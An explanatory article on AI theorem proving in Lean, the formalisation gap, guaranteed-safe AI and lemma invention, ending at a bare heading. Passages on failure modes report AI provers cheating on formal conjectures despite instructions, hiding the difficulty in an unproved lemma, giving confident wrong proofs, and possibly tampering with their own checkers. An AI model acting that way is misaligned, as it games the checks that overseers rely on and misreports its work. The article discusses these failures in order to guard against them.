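# Proving Given Theorems and Choosing What to Prove: Goal Selection and Agency in AI Mathematics

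## Formal proofs, open problems and the idea of guaranteed-safe AI

Automated theorem proving is the use of computer programs to find proofs of mathematical statements. In its usual form, given-theorem proving, someone else chooses the statement beforehand, and the work ends when a checking program accepts a proof. In open-ended mathematical research, mathematicians also choose the conjectures, definitions and directions, and no one specifies in advance what would count as finishing. The difference matters to AI safety because some researchers hope to make powerful AI systems safe by demanding mathematical proofs about what those systems will do. That plan requires much less of AI if a machine only has to prove the statements people give it than if it must also work out what to prove.

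### The vocabulary of proof

An axiom is a statement that mathematicians accept without proof as a starting point. A definition gives a new word its meaning in terms of old ones. For example, a number is rational if it equals $a/b$ for whole numbers $a$ and $b$ with $b \neq 0$, and a real number is irrational if it is not rational. A theorem is a statement that someone has proved from the axioms and definitions. A lemma is a theorem used mainly to help prove another theorem, and a conjecture is a statement that someone believes but nobody has yet proved. Fermat's Last Theorem was a conjecture for over 350 years, despite its name. According to the Lean project's account, its statement is very simple (if $x$, $y$, $z$ and $n$ are positive integers and $n \geq 3$, then $x^n + y^n \neq z^n$), but the proof that Andrew Wiles completed with Richard Taylor in the 1990s draws on many areas of mathematics.

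The proof that $\sqrt{2}$ is irrational uses one lemma, that if the square of a whole number is even, so is the number. Suppose that $\sqrt{2} = a/b$, with the fraction in lowest terms. Squaring gives $a^2 = 2b^2$, so $a^2$ is even, and by the lemma $a = 2c$ for some whole number $c$. Substituting gives $4c^2 = 2b^2$, hence $b^2 = 2c^2$, and $b$ is even too. But then 2 divides both $a$ and $b$, which contradicts the assumption that the fraction is in lowest terms, so no such fraction exists.

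A human reader silently supplies several things here, for instance that every fraction has a form in lowest terms. A formal proof leaves nothing for the reader to supply. It begins with a formal statement, a sentence in a language whose grammar and meaning are exact. One formal version of the claim about $\sqrt{2}$ is

$$\neg\,\exists\, a, b \in \mathbb{N},\; b \neq 0 \,\wedge\, a^2 = 2b^2,$$

which reads "there are no natural numbers $a$ and $b$, with $b$ not zero, such that $a^2 = 2b^2$". Once someone has asked a person or a machine to prove exactly this sentence, it is the target statement.

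Formal proofs are written with software called a proof assistant. The user writes both the statement and the proof, and the program checks them, while an automated prover takes only the statement and tries to find a proof itself (van Doorn, 2024, *The internals of Lean*). Much recent AI work in mathematics uses Lean, a proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura began in 2013. Its community library, Mathlib, held about 283,000 theorems in July 2026, according to the university lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*.

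Lean's proof checker is called the kernel. The Lean reference manual describes it as a minimal program that only checks proofs written in Lean's core language. Everything else, including the "tactics" that let a user write one line where the full proof needs hundreds, produces proofs in that language and passes them to the kernel. A bug in a tactic, or a mistake by an AI system writing the proof, can therefore waste time but cannot by itself turn a false statement into a theorem. Logicians call this design the de Bruijn criterion. *What is the kernel?* explains that its purpose is to let people verify a proof without trusting the complex software that helped produce it.

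### Finding a proof and checking one

Checking a formal proof is easy because the checker only has to test whether each step follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. This takes no insight, and the work grows with the length of the proof and the calculation its steps contain. Finding a proof is harder because there are so many possible sequences of steps. If ten moves are available at every point and the shortest proof takes twenty moves, there are $10^{20}$ sequences of that length, and very few of them may be proofs. Practical systems use learned guesses to avoid most of these sequences. The guesses can be unreliable, since a wrong one leads only to a failed check.

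In 2026, a team of AI agents running an Anthropic model wrote the first computer-verified proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, on a platform that researchers at Columbia University's DAPLab (2026) had helped to build. DAPLab reports that the run took 11 days and that the result is more than five times the size of Mathlib. Anthropic counts 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of Lean, most of them machine-written. Nobody has to read all those lines to verify the proof, because Lean checked it. The proof rests on Lean's three standard axioms. The agents' plan closely followed Wiles's original proof, so they wrote out known mathematics in full detail rather than discovering the argument themselves.

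A successful check establishes that the proof proves the formal statement, but not that the formal statement expresses what somebody had in mind. The difference between the formal statement and the intended one is the formalisation gap. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* illustrates it with the claim that every prime number greater than 2 is odd. A faithful version quantifies over all $p$ and assumes that $p$ is prime and that $2 < p$. Replacing $2 < p$ with $p = 4$ gives the statement that every prime number equal to 4 is odd. This is vacuously true because no such number exists, and Lean accepts a two-step proof of it under the name "primes_are_odd". Someone who saw only the name and the tick beside it would believe that Lean had verified the original claim.

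Anyone who reads this statement will catch the error, but in a longer one the error can be several definitions deep. According to the same lecture, AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's Lean-based prover, trained on about a million competition problems that a machine had translated into formal statements, far more than people could check against the originals.

Lean's developers have built a tool, Comparator, that prevents a prover from passing off a proof of an easier statement as a proof of the one it was given. A person first writes the target statement in a trusted file, and Comparator then confirms that a submitted proof proves that same statement, uses only permitted axioms and passes Lean's kernel. Comparator doesn't detect mistakes in the trusted file, and the Lean manual lists human error in that file among the risks that remain after the strictest check it describes.

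### Two mathematical tasks

A mathematician might ask a colleague or a machine to prove that the square root of 2 is irrational, or to find out what is worth proving about a new class of graphs. A graph is a set of points (vertices) with lines (edges) joining some of them.

In the $\sqrt{2}$ task, the statement, axioms and definitions are given, and the solver chooses only how to prove the statement. The solver may argue by even and odd numbers, as above, or by unique factorisation into primes, and may prove any lemmas that help. With any of these methods, the task is finished when the checker accepts a proof of the target statement, so people will agree on whether it is finished even if they disagree about other mathematical questions.

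For the graph task, suppose that nobody has studied the graphs in which every edge belongs to exactly one triangle, and that the researcher is given only this definition. The number of edges in such a graph is always a multiple of three, because the triangles divide the edges among themselves without overlap. This takes one line to prove and has few interesting consequences. The researcher could also ask how many edges such a graph can have if it has $n$ vertices. This is the Ruzsa–Szemerédi problem, which combinatorialists have worked on since the 1970s and which is closely related to the study of evenly spaced patterns in sets of whole numbers. A checker would treat proofs of either kind of result in the same way, so the researcher has to recognize that the second question deserves years of work. The researcher may also decide that a slightly different definition would be more fruitful.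 Nothing in the request determines when to stop. The researcher stops when the results seem good enough or the questions run out, and colleagues may reasonably disagree with that judgement.

Not every question about graphs is this open-ended. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their unpublished research to test AI systems, and the sixth concerns graphs. It uses the Laplacian $L$ of a graph, a matrix that encodes which vertices are joined. For a set of vertices $S$, let $L_S$ be the Laplacian of the graph that keeps only the edges inside $S$. The set is "$\epsilon$-light" if $\epsilon L - L_S$ is positive semidefinite, which means roughly that the edges inside $S$ carry at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the graph's weight in every direction. The question is whether there is a constant $c > 0$ such that, for every $\epsilon$ between 0 and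 1, every graph with vertex set $V$ has an $\epsilon$-light set of at least $c\epsilon|V|$ vertices. This is hard, but it is much closer to the $\sqrt{2}$ task than to the graph task, because someone else has already invented the notion of an $\epsilon$-light set and noticed that the answer would be useful. The solver must find out whether the answer is yes or no, and then prove it.

The eleven mathematicians behind the trial divide research into choosing the questions, developing theories and definitions to approach them, and finding and proving the answers. They test only the proving. Most of their ten questions came from lemmas in larger works, and they note that recognising such lemmas as the crucial steps takes significant effort. They also deny that research consists mainly of solving old, well-specified problems. Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, about the shape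 of three-dimensional spaces, was possible only because William Thurston had found a new way to think about geometric objects and Richard Hamilton had invented a kind of dynamics that explains how they change. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) continued the project with a more formal benchmark and graded answers from four AI systems. A high score on such tests is good evidence that a system can prove given theorems at research level, but weak evidence about the graph task, which the first trial deliberately left out.

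### Guaranteed-safe AI

Computer programs are mathematical objects, so one can prove theorems about them. The statement "This program never reads memory outside its allotted range" can be a target for proof, just as "$\sqrt{2}$ is irrational" can. Engineers already verify some software and some aircraft controllers this way. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes doing the same for AI systems, because testing can find failures but cannot show that none remain. Under this family of proposals, called guaranteed-safe AI, people would use an AI system only with a quantitative guarantee about its behaviour.

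The guarantee has three components: a safety specification, a world model and a verifier. The safety specification describes mathematically which behaviours or effects are acceptable. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. People mostly care about outcomes, such as whether a car hits someone, but without a world model a proof can only relate the system's inputs to its outputs, such as the steering command the computer sends. The verifier provides assurance that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The strongest assurance is a formal proof that no violation can occur in the model. The verifier may instead prove an upper limit on the probability of a violation, and the proposal allows weaker guarantees where neither proof is achievable.

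One of their examples is an AI system that translates software from the programming language C into Rust. The specification requires the new program to do what the old one did and to be free of certain classes of security flaw. The world model can be small because it only has to cover the inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do. Another example is a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA and must reject any sequence that could help to make a pathogen. Its world model has to describe how molecular structure relates to disease, which is a far larger task.

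Because the proof holds only relative to the world model, errors in the model weaken the guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues show this with a simple calculation. Suppose a proof covers $n$ steps of a system's operation, and the world model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step. Then we should expect the system to meet its specification in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. If $\epsilon$ is one in a thousand and $n$ is a thousand, that lower bound is about 37 per cent, even if the proof is flawless.

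The proposal is attractive because checking a proof is easier than finding one. An AI system can search for the proof even if the system and its methods are too complicated for anyone to understand, and a simple program then checks the result. According to the paper, a few hundred lines of human-written code can be enough for the checker. People need to understand and trust only that code, not the AI that finds the proof.

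Even a small proof checker can have bugs. In July 2026 Lean's developers repaired two flaws in its kernel, either of which would have let a malicious program pass off a false statement as proved. Their main remedy is to run several independently written checkers on the same proof, because disagreement between them exposes bugs that one alone would miss. The problem seems manageable because the kernel is small enough for people to inspect and rebuild.

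The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency funds the largest programme in this line. Its revised plan of May 2026, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, keeps the same division of labour. Part of the plan relies on certificates, mathematical objects whose checkable properties imply that a system is safe. The standard example is a Lyapunov function, which behaves like the energy of a pendulum with friction. If it falls along every path the system can take, the system must settle down. An AI system can search for such a function where no person could write one by hand, and checking a candidate takes far less work than finding it. But Ammann observes that as machines take over more of the search, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people must audit these.

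A checker tests a proof against a statement that someone or something has to choose. For an AI system, the statement has the form "this system satisfies specification $S$ in world model $W$", and nobody can write it down without first defining $S$ and $W$. The formalisation gap arises here too, with higher stakes. A specification that forbids a chatbot to give harmful advice needs a formal definition of harm. If that definition were poor, the checker would still accept a proof that the chatbot satisfies it, just as it accepts the theorem about primes equal to 4.

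Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally like the public to decide, through collective deliberation, which risks a specification should allow. They also expect AI systems to suggest and criticise specifications, and to build world models where the surroundings are too complex for people to describe by hand. So the proposal already gives machines some part in choosing what to prove. If people can write $S$ and $W$ themselves, or can reliably audit drafts of them, the AI's remaining work resembles the $\sqrt{2}$ task. If writing them is more like the graph task, either people must do that research, at human speed, or a machine must do more than prove what it is given.

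## How a machine searches for a proof of a given statement

Lean keeps a list of goals, the statements that a proof in progress still has to establish. The list starts with one goal, the target statement. The user or an AI system enters a tactic, a command for one proof step, and Lean either rejects it with an error message or replaces the current goal with whatever remains to be proved. The proof is complete when the list is empty and Lean's kernel accepts the result.

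Proof search is therefore a sequential decision problem, like playing chess or planning a route. The state $s$ is the list of goals, each with the assumptions available for proving it. An action $a$ is a tactic, and Lean computes the state that follows. The reward is 1 if the kernel accepts a finished proof and 0 otherwise. To prove a target $g$ is to find tactics $a_1, \dots, a_n$ such that

$$[g] \xrightarrow{a_1} s_1 \xrightarrow{a_2} s_2 \cdots \xrightarrow{a_n} [\;],$$

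where $[\;]$ is the empty list. Whoever poses the problem chooses the starting state $[g]$, and the prover chooses the tactics.

Searching for a proof is easier than most planning outside mathematics because Lean computes exactly what each step does and the machine can freely undo any step. It is harder than chess because a tactic can contain any formula, so there is no fixed list of moves. The reward is also uninformative until the proof is complete, since an attempt that stops one step short receives the same reward, zero, as one that made no progress.

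### A small theorem, step by step

Call a natural number $k$ even if $k = r + r$ for some natural number $r$. The target is that the sum of two even numbers is even:

$$\forall\, m, n \in \mathbb{N},\; \mathrm{Even}(m) \to \mathrm{Even}(n) \to \mathrm{Even}(m+n).$$

A short proof runs as follows.

| Step | Assumptions afterwards | Goal afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | none | the target statement |
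| Take any $m$ and $n$, and assume that both are even | $m$ is even, $n$ is even | $m + n$ is even |
| Unpack what "even" means in the assumptions | $m = a + a$, $n = b + b$ | $m + n$ is even |
| Offer $a + b$ as the number whose double is $m + n$ | the same | $m + n = (a+b) + (a+b)$ |
| Substitute for $m$ and $n$ | the same | $(a+a) + (b+b) = (a+b) + (a+b)$ |
| Rearrange the sum | | no goals left |

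The third step needs some foresight, because Lean accepts any number there. If the prover supplies $a$, the goal becomes $(a+a)+(b+b) = a+a$, which is false unless $b$ is zero. Lean gives no error, because the step is legal, and the prover may try many more tactics before it abandons the goal.

A prover could also have started with induction on $m$ instead of unpacking the assumptions. This replaces the goal with two cases, $m = 0$ and $m + 1$, where the second assumes that the claim holds for $m$. The first case is easy, since $0 + n = n$. In the second, $m + 1$ is even, so $m$ is odd, and the assumed claim doesn't help because it covers only even $m$. A prover with access to Mathlib can close the original goal with a single tactic that cites this theorem, which is already in the library.

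A prover needs only one successful tactic for each goal, but it must prove every goal that tactic produces. A good search method must track both requirements.

### Guiding the search

Modern provers use a language model to guess which tactics are worth trying. *GPT-f*, by Polu and Sutskever (2020), introduced the approach that most later systems of this kind followed. According to *Proving Theorems Recursively* (2024), its model reads the current goals and proposes several next steps, the proof assistant runs them, and the program adds the resulting states to a tree. It then expands whichever unexplored state has the highest score, where the score of a state reached by steps $a_1, \dots, a_n$ is

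$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(a_i \mid s_{i-1}),$$

the log of the probability that the model gave to that sequence of steps. This favours proofs made of typical-looking steps. It contains no estimate of how much is left to prove, and every extra step can only lower the score, so the method is biased towards short paths.

*HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (2022) handles the splitting of goals more directly. Its search graph links a goal to the whole set of goals that a tactic produces, so one tactic might lead from $g$ to $g_5$ alone and another from $g$ to both $g_0$ and $g_1$. The program repeatedly selects a promising partial proof, tries new tactics on the unproved goals at its edge, and passes estimates of success back towards the root. In the example above, repeated failure at the false equation would lower the estimate for offering $a$, and the search would turn to other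 numbers. The program has a proof once some choice of tactics leaves no goal open below the root.

### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combines a language model with AlphaZero, the reinforcement-learning algorithm that DeepMind had earlier used for chess, shogi and Go. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that led to reward. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how a version of its Gemini model translated problems into formal statements for AlphaProof to train on. AlphaProof searched for a proof or a disproof of each statement, and DeepMind used every proof that Lean verified to train it for the next, harder problems.

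Mistranslations do little harm at this stage, because a mistranslated problem is still a formal statement to prove or disprove and so still works as an exercise. They matter much more when people care about the particular statement, as at a competition. For the 2024 Olympiad, DeepMind had people translate the six problems by hand.

Each node in the search is an unfinished proof. When a tactic splits a goal into several, AlphaProof scores the step by the hardest of them, according to *AlphaProof Paper*, domrigby's reading notes on a post by AlphaProof co-author Julian Schrittwieser. In the induction above, this would keep the easy zero case from making that branch look promising.

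AlphaProof also kept training during the competition. The learning algorithm cannot learn from a problem that is too hard, because every attempt scores zero. AlphaProof instead generated variations of the problem and trained on proofs of those until it could solve the original. Rute (2024), relaying an interview with DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli, gives the examples of restricting the claim to even numbers, to rational numbers, or to numbers below some bound. AlphaProof chose these statements itself, but only as practice for a problem the organisers had set.

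AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A companion system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and neither solved the two in combinatorics. The combined score was 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. The contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours, whereas the systems needed up to three days for some problems.

### General models in a simple loop

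By 2026 the strongest provers relied less on specialized search algorithms. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a DeepMind system in which a general language model edits a Lean file. The file contains the target statement with a placeholder, `sorry`, where the proof should go. The model writes a partial proof, Lean returns errors and open goals, and the model revises. The full version adds AlphaProof as a tool for filling gaps, and a second group of models that rank partial proofs so the search can build on the better ones.

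Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the full system on 353 formalised open problems posed by Paul Erdős, and it proved nine, for a few hundred dollars each. It also proved 44 of 492 open conjectures about integer sequences. A basic version without the ranking or AlphaProof later solved the same nine Erdős problems, but cost more on the hardest ones. They tried the basic version only on those nine, so it is unknown whether it would have solved any problems that the full system missed.

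*h1* (Moalla, Rammal et al., 2026) took this simplification further and reported the best formal results of the year on several benchmarks. Its program, also called h1, lets a general model edit one Lean file, search Mathlib and test fragments of proof. When the model submits the file, a separate validator compares it with the original statement. If the validator rejects the file, a language model summarizes the progress and failed approaches so far, and the next round starts from that summary. The program does not specify how to divide up the problem or which branch to explore.

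| Target statements | Solved by h1 |
|---|---|
| PutnamBench, undergraduate competition problems | 670 of 672 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2026 | 6 of 6 |
| FATE-X, algebra at or beyond doctoral-exam level | 90 of 100 |
| Research conjectures with a known informal solution | 78 of 100 |
| FormalQualBench, theorems at doctoral-exam level | 14 of 23 |
| Targets selected as open problems | 8 of 236 |

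The PutnamBench result used OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the other results used its GPT-5.6 Sol. The Olympiad problems cost about eight dollars each to solve. On other problems, one accepted proof took 95 hours of active work, and one ran to 7,124 lines. Some of the benchmark solutions may have been in the models' training data, and Moalla and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure this. The 2026 Olympiad problems, however, are newer than the model that solved them.

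A simple loop isn't always enough. With the same language model, the full AlphaProof Nexus solved Erdős problem 125, while all sixteen of h1's attempts ended with Lean timing out. Still, the results suggest that a strong general model can do much of what designers used to build into the search. The model still makes moves and Lean still checks them, but the state now includes a draft file, error messages and notes, and the model backtracks by rewriting its draft.

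### Research problems with fixed statements

First Proof sets its problems in ordinary mathematical language and accepts answers in prose, so expert referees judge the proofs instead of a proof checker. In the first batch, in February 2026, public models gave confident proofs of all ten problems, and two were correct, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) claims that at least five proofs by an unreleased model were probably correct, and withdraws an earlier claim about another. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested strategies to retry and chose the best of several attempts, so this was not a clean test of the model alone.

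For the second batch, the organisers ran the systems themselves, without human help, and about thirty referees graded the answers. On seven of the ten problems, at least one of the four systems gave an answer that passed. *First Proof Second Batch* reports that one system solved a problem about random differential equations in a new way that impressed the referees, while none made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry. The referees often found that the systems had worked out routine steps in meticulous detail but dismissed the hardest step as a standard argument. Tsoukalas and colleagues saw a similar pattern in failed formal proofs, where their agent often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the target. Telling the agent not to do this didn't help. In Lean the gap is obvious because a placeholder marks the missing proof, but in a prose proof a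 referee has to find it.

First Proof (2026) announced that the best system in its third batch, in October 2026, was ProofCouncil, which solved nine of ten problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own, for $36. Together, the systems solved all ten, though one built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 solved none. Every problem had a human proof of at most twelve pages, so the organisers knew beforehand that each could be settled fairly briefly. Nobody knows that beforehand about an open problem or a new safety specification.

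In August 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal version of its model Astra had solved ten open problems. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists the results, which include better upper bounds on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space and the existence of a non-sofic group. (A group is an algebraic structure that describes symmetries, and a sofic one can be approximated by finite permutations.) OpenAI says the computation used to find the ten solutions cost about $2,000 in total. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then wrote a Lean proof for each.

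OpenAI did not say how many problems it had tried, as Willison (2026) pointed out at the time. Ten successes in twelve attempts would mean something very different from ten in a thousand. For a larger release in October, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to a model and claimed results on 372. By OpenAI's count, 63 per cent of those results were full solutions, or about 234 solutions and 6 per cent of the problems posed.

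Even a published success rate can mislead. DeepMind screened 700 Erdős problems listed as open and counted 13 successes, but *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that some of these were existing solutions found in the literature. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tries to avoid such misleading results by testing models on open conjectures drawn at random.

Mathematicians also objected to how OpenAI presented the ten August results. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University says the sphere-packing proof depends on an argument he and a collaborator published in 2016, which OpenAI's paper presented as its own. Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge found that the key step in the work on non-sofic groups combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. He blamed the publicity and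 thought OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to give proper credit. In its announcement, OpenAI had written that there had been no progress on the problems for at least a decade, but it later changed that wording. The company told the magazine that it took responsibility for the correctness of the results and would make small updates to the paper.

Neither mathematician claims in the article that the proofs are wrong. A Lean certificate cannot settle who deserves credit, because the checker has no information about where an argument came from. The dispute is still relevant to how the machine found its proofs. If Fournier-Facio is right, it did so by persistently combining published ideas. That may be enough for someone who wants a particular theorem proved, but it is weaker evidence that the machine can invent a new approach.

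In September, OpenAI made the bigger claim that a still stronger model had shown that the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can develop a singularity in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes another argument over credit, about unpublished work by outside mathematicians. In early December, AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, a feed of news summaries, carried reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had posted a Lean proof, written with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question about prime numbers. Such headlines are weak evidence for so large a claim. Both problems count here as given theorems because people stated them long before any machine worked on them.

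### When the target is fixed but something is still wrong

The most common problem is the formalisation gap. Moalla and colleagues found several wrongly formalised statements in a public collection of conjectures when h1 produced surprisingly short disproofs. The formal version of the Poincaré conjecture, for instance, lacked a hypothesis. Tsoukalas and colleagues found a subtler case in Erdős problem 125, which asks whether a certain set of numbers has positive "density". Density has several technical meanings, and their system found a proof for one of them. The wording was then changed to "lower density", and the system had to solve the problem again.

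Finding a proof can be a reason to suspect the statement, because errors in formalising a hard problem often make it easy. Suppose 1,000 open conjectures have been formalised, 50 contain an error that makes them easy to settle, and a prover can settle all 50 but only 3 per cent of the rest. It will settle about 78 statements, 50 of which are misstated. The 3 per cent is close to h1's rate on open targets, and the other numbers are invented. This risk explains why Tsoukalas and colleagues had experts review the statement after each success on an Erdős problem.

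Hidden axioms are another danger. If a file adds an axiom that contradicts the others, such as $0 = 1$, then every statement has a proof, including the target. An extra axiom can also enter less obviously. Lean has a tactic that settles a calculation by running compiled code, and a theorem proved that way depends on the assumption that the compiler is correct. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and validators use this list to reject added assumptions. They also reject proofs that still contain the `sorry` placeholder.

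The checker can be faulty too, as Lean's two kernel bugs of July 2026 showed. A human mathematician is unlikely to stumble on a proof that passes only because of a bug, but a machine that tries thousands of candidates and counts any accepted one as a success is more likely to, especially when it cannot find a valid proof. The Next Web reports that some DeepMind agents cheated on formalised conjectures after being told not to, so instructions are weak protection. It is safer to keep the target statement and the validator where the prover cannot change them, and to run a second, independently written checker.

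### What an audit establishes

Someone auditing a formal proof reads the target statement and the definitions it uses, looks at the list of axioms, and confirms that the checker accepted a proof of exactly that statement. *LeanMarathon* (2026), a system for translating research papers into Lean, makes part of this easier by taking its target statements from a separate file, as Comparator does.

The definitions deserve the most attention. If someone had defined "$k$ is even" in the earlier example as "$k = r + s$ for some $r$ and $s$", every number would be even, since $k = k + 0$, and Lean would still accept the theorem about sums. An auditor can catch this error by asking for proofs of simple facts. The bad definition passes the test that 2 is even but fails the test that 3 is not even. Tsoukalas and colleagues similarly required their system to prove that each formal definition of an integer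 sequence gave the right first few terms before it attempted the conjecture. Such tests can miss errors, because two sequences may agree for ten terms and differ later, so people also reviewed the results.

The work of auditing a formal statement depends mostly on its definitions. Fermat's Last Theorem needs only whole numbers, addition and powers, so a careful reader can audit its statement in minutes, however long the proof. A statement about non-sofic groups takes more specialised knowledge, and a statement about a chatbot doing no harm would take far more. Machines can produce proofs faster than people can audit statements. Of OpenAI's 372 results in October, 42 per cent came with complete Lean proofs, but Leech and colleagues wrote four days after the release that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

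If the audit succeeds and the checker is sound, the intended statement follows from the accepted axioms, even if the machine was trying to deceive its users. A safety theorem would still hold only for the world model it assumes.

### Planning with symbols

Proof search is goal-directed planning in a fairly plain sense. The machine predicts which steps will bring it closer to a proof, sets subgoals, and drops those that don't help. The longer proofs also depend on lemmas that the machine invents. But it doesn't choose the statement to prove. In h1, even the persistence comes partly from outside the model, because the surrounding program starts another round whenever the validator rejects a proof, and its prompts include an instruction not to give up merely because a problem is open. With Claude Opus 4.8, this loop solved 83 of the FATE-X problems. The same model solved 73 with h1's prompt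 and Lean tools inside Claude Code, a general coding program, where it could stop early.

In AlphaProof, a state is a list of formulas, an action is a line of Lean, and the only consequence of an action is another list of formulas. A machine could excel at this without representing people, computers or the physical world. Its plans concern only the proof, and whether it should count as an agent depends on the definition of agency.

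AlphaProof could only enter proof steps because of the tools people gave it, not because proving a theorem requires that limit. Claude Code normally also gives a model a shell, which lets it run arbitrary commands on a computer. A model proving the same theorem there could make plans that involve other files and programs, including the ones that check its work.

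## Lemmas and definitions invented on the way to a given theorem

A prover given a theorem to prove still chooses everything else in the proof, including lemmas and definitions about things that don't appear in the theorem. Logicians have a good idea of how useful these lemmas and definitions are, because they have worked out what happens to proofs without them.

### The cut rule

In 1935 the German logician Gerhard Gentzen published a formal system of proof in which each line has the form $\Gamma \vdash B$, meaning that $B$ follows from the assumptions in $\Gamma$. One of its rules, the cut rule, describes the use of a lemma:

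$$\frac{\Gamma \vdash A \qquad \Gamma, A \vdash B}{\Gamma \vdash B}$$

If $A$ follows from the assumptions, and $B$ follows from the same assumptions together with $A$, then $B$ follows from the assumptions alone. The lemma $A$ does not appear in the conclusion. In the proof that $\sqrt{2}$ is irrational, $A$ is the claim that a whole number is even if its square is even.

If a program works backwards from the target using Gentzen's rules without cut, every formula it produces is a piece of the target or the assumptions, apart from the terms it substitutes for variables. With the cut rule, $A$ can be any formula, and $B$ does not directly indicate which one would help.

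Gentzen also proved the cut-elimination theorem, by which any statement of first-order logic that can be proved with cuts can also be proved without them. (In first-order logic, one can make statements about "all numbers" but not about "all sets of numbers".) His method replaces each use of a lemma with a copy of the lemma's proof, adapted to the case at hand, so in principle a prover never has to invent a lemma.

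The cost is length. Suppose a proof has a chain of $n$ lemmas, each of which uses the previous one twice. Without lemmas, the proof repeats the earliest argument about $2^n$ times. General lemmas, which apply to all objects of some kind, can save far more than this. In 1979 Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov each found a series of theorems whose proofs grow slowly if lemmas are allowed, but whose shortest lemma-free proofs grow at least as fast as a tower of $n$ twos:

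$$2,\quad 2^2 = 4,\quad 2^{2^2} = 16,\quad 2^{2^{2^2}} = 65{,}536,\quad 2^{65{,}536},\ \dots$$

The fifth of these numbers has 19,729 digits. The series eventually outgrows any fixed tower of exponentials, such as $2^{2^{2^n}}$, because the height of its own tower keeps increasing. Statman and Orevkov constructed their theorems as extreme cases, and many ordinary theorems have manageable proofs without lemmas. But a prover that doesn't invent lemmas will have no practical way to prove some easy theorems.

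### Boolos's curious inference

The philosopher George Boolos gave a small example in his article "A Curious Inference" (1987). It has five axioms, here with 1 and $n+1$ in place of Boolos's abstract symbols:

$$f(n,1) = 2, \qquad f(1,n+1) = f(1,n)+2, \qquad f(m+1,n+1) = f(m, f(m+1,n)),$$
$$D(1), \qquad D(n) \to D(n+1).$$

The theorem to prove is $D(f(5,5))$. It is obviously true, because $D$ holds of 1 and, whenever it holds of a number, it also holds of the next. The difficulty is the size of $f(5,5)$. The axioms make $f(1,n)$ equal to $2n$, $f(2,n)$ equal to $2^n$, and $f(3,n)$ a tower of $n$ twos. $f(4,4)$ is a tower of 65,536 twos, and $f(5,5)$ is much larger.

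The obvious proof goes from $D(1)$ to $D(2)$ to $D(3)$ and so on. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022) explain in *Who Finds the Short Proof?* that Boolos showed any proof in a first-order system without cuts needs a number of steps comparable to $f(5,5)$, which is too many for anyone to physically write down.

Boolos also found a proof of ordinary length, which depends on a definition that refers to sets of numbers. A set is inductive if it contains 1 and contains $n+1$ whenever it contains $n$. $N$ is the collection of things that belong to every inductive set. A slightly simplified version of the proof follows.

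1. The things with property $D$ form an inductive set, so everything in $N$ has property $D$. It is enough to show that $f(5,5)$ is in $N$.
2. Call a number $m$ tame if $f(m,n)$ is in $N$ for every $n$ in $N$. The number 1 is tame, because $f(1,1) = 2$ is in $N$ and each later value is the previous one plus 2.
3. If $m$ is tame, so is $m+1$. The value $f(m+1,1) = 2$ is in $N$. And if $f(m+1,n)$ is in $N$, then so is $f(m+1,n+1)$, because it equals $f(m, f(m+1,n))$ and $m$ is tame.
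4. So 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 are tame. Since 5 is in $N$, so is $f(5,5)$.

The proof never calculates $f(5,5)$. Inductive sets and tameness do not appear in the target, and a prover that only broke the target into parts would never find them.

Benzmüller and colleagues gave the problem to several automated provers that can reason about sets and properties, but none could solve it unaided. The researchers then added two definitions by hand, one for inductive sets and one for the claim that $f(x,y)$ belongs to all of them. With these, the prover E found the remaining lemmas and finished in 13.8 seconds. When they combined the two definitions into one, E needed about 0.3 seconds.

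Provers of this type don't invent such definitions because they are designed around cut-free search, which keeps the number of options manageable. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) notes that these provers can guess some useful formulas during a search, but that this ability is still much too weak in general. Benzmüller and colleagues think a recipe could produce the missing definitions, since the axioms for $f$ already have an inductive form and the definitions follow it closely. A language model that writes Lean could also recall them, because $N$ is a standard way to define the natural numbers. Boolos's example shows how much a good definition can shorten a proof, but a harder test of invention is a target that needs a definition or lemma nobody has yet connected with it.

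### Fermat's Last Theorem

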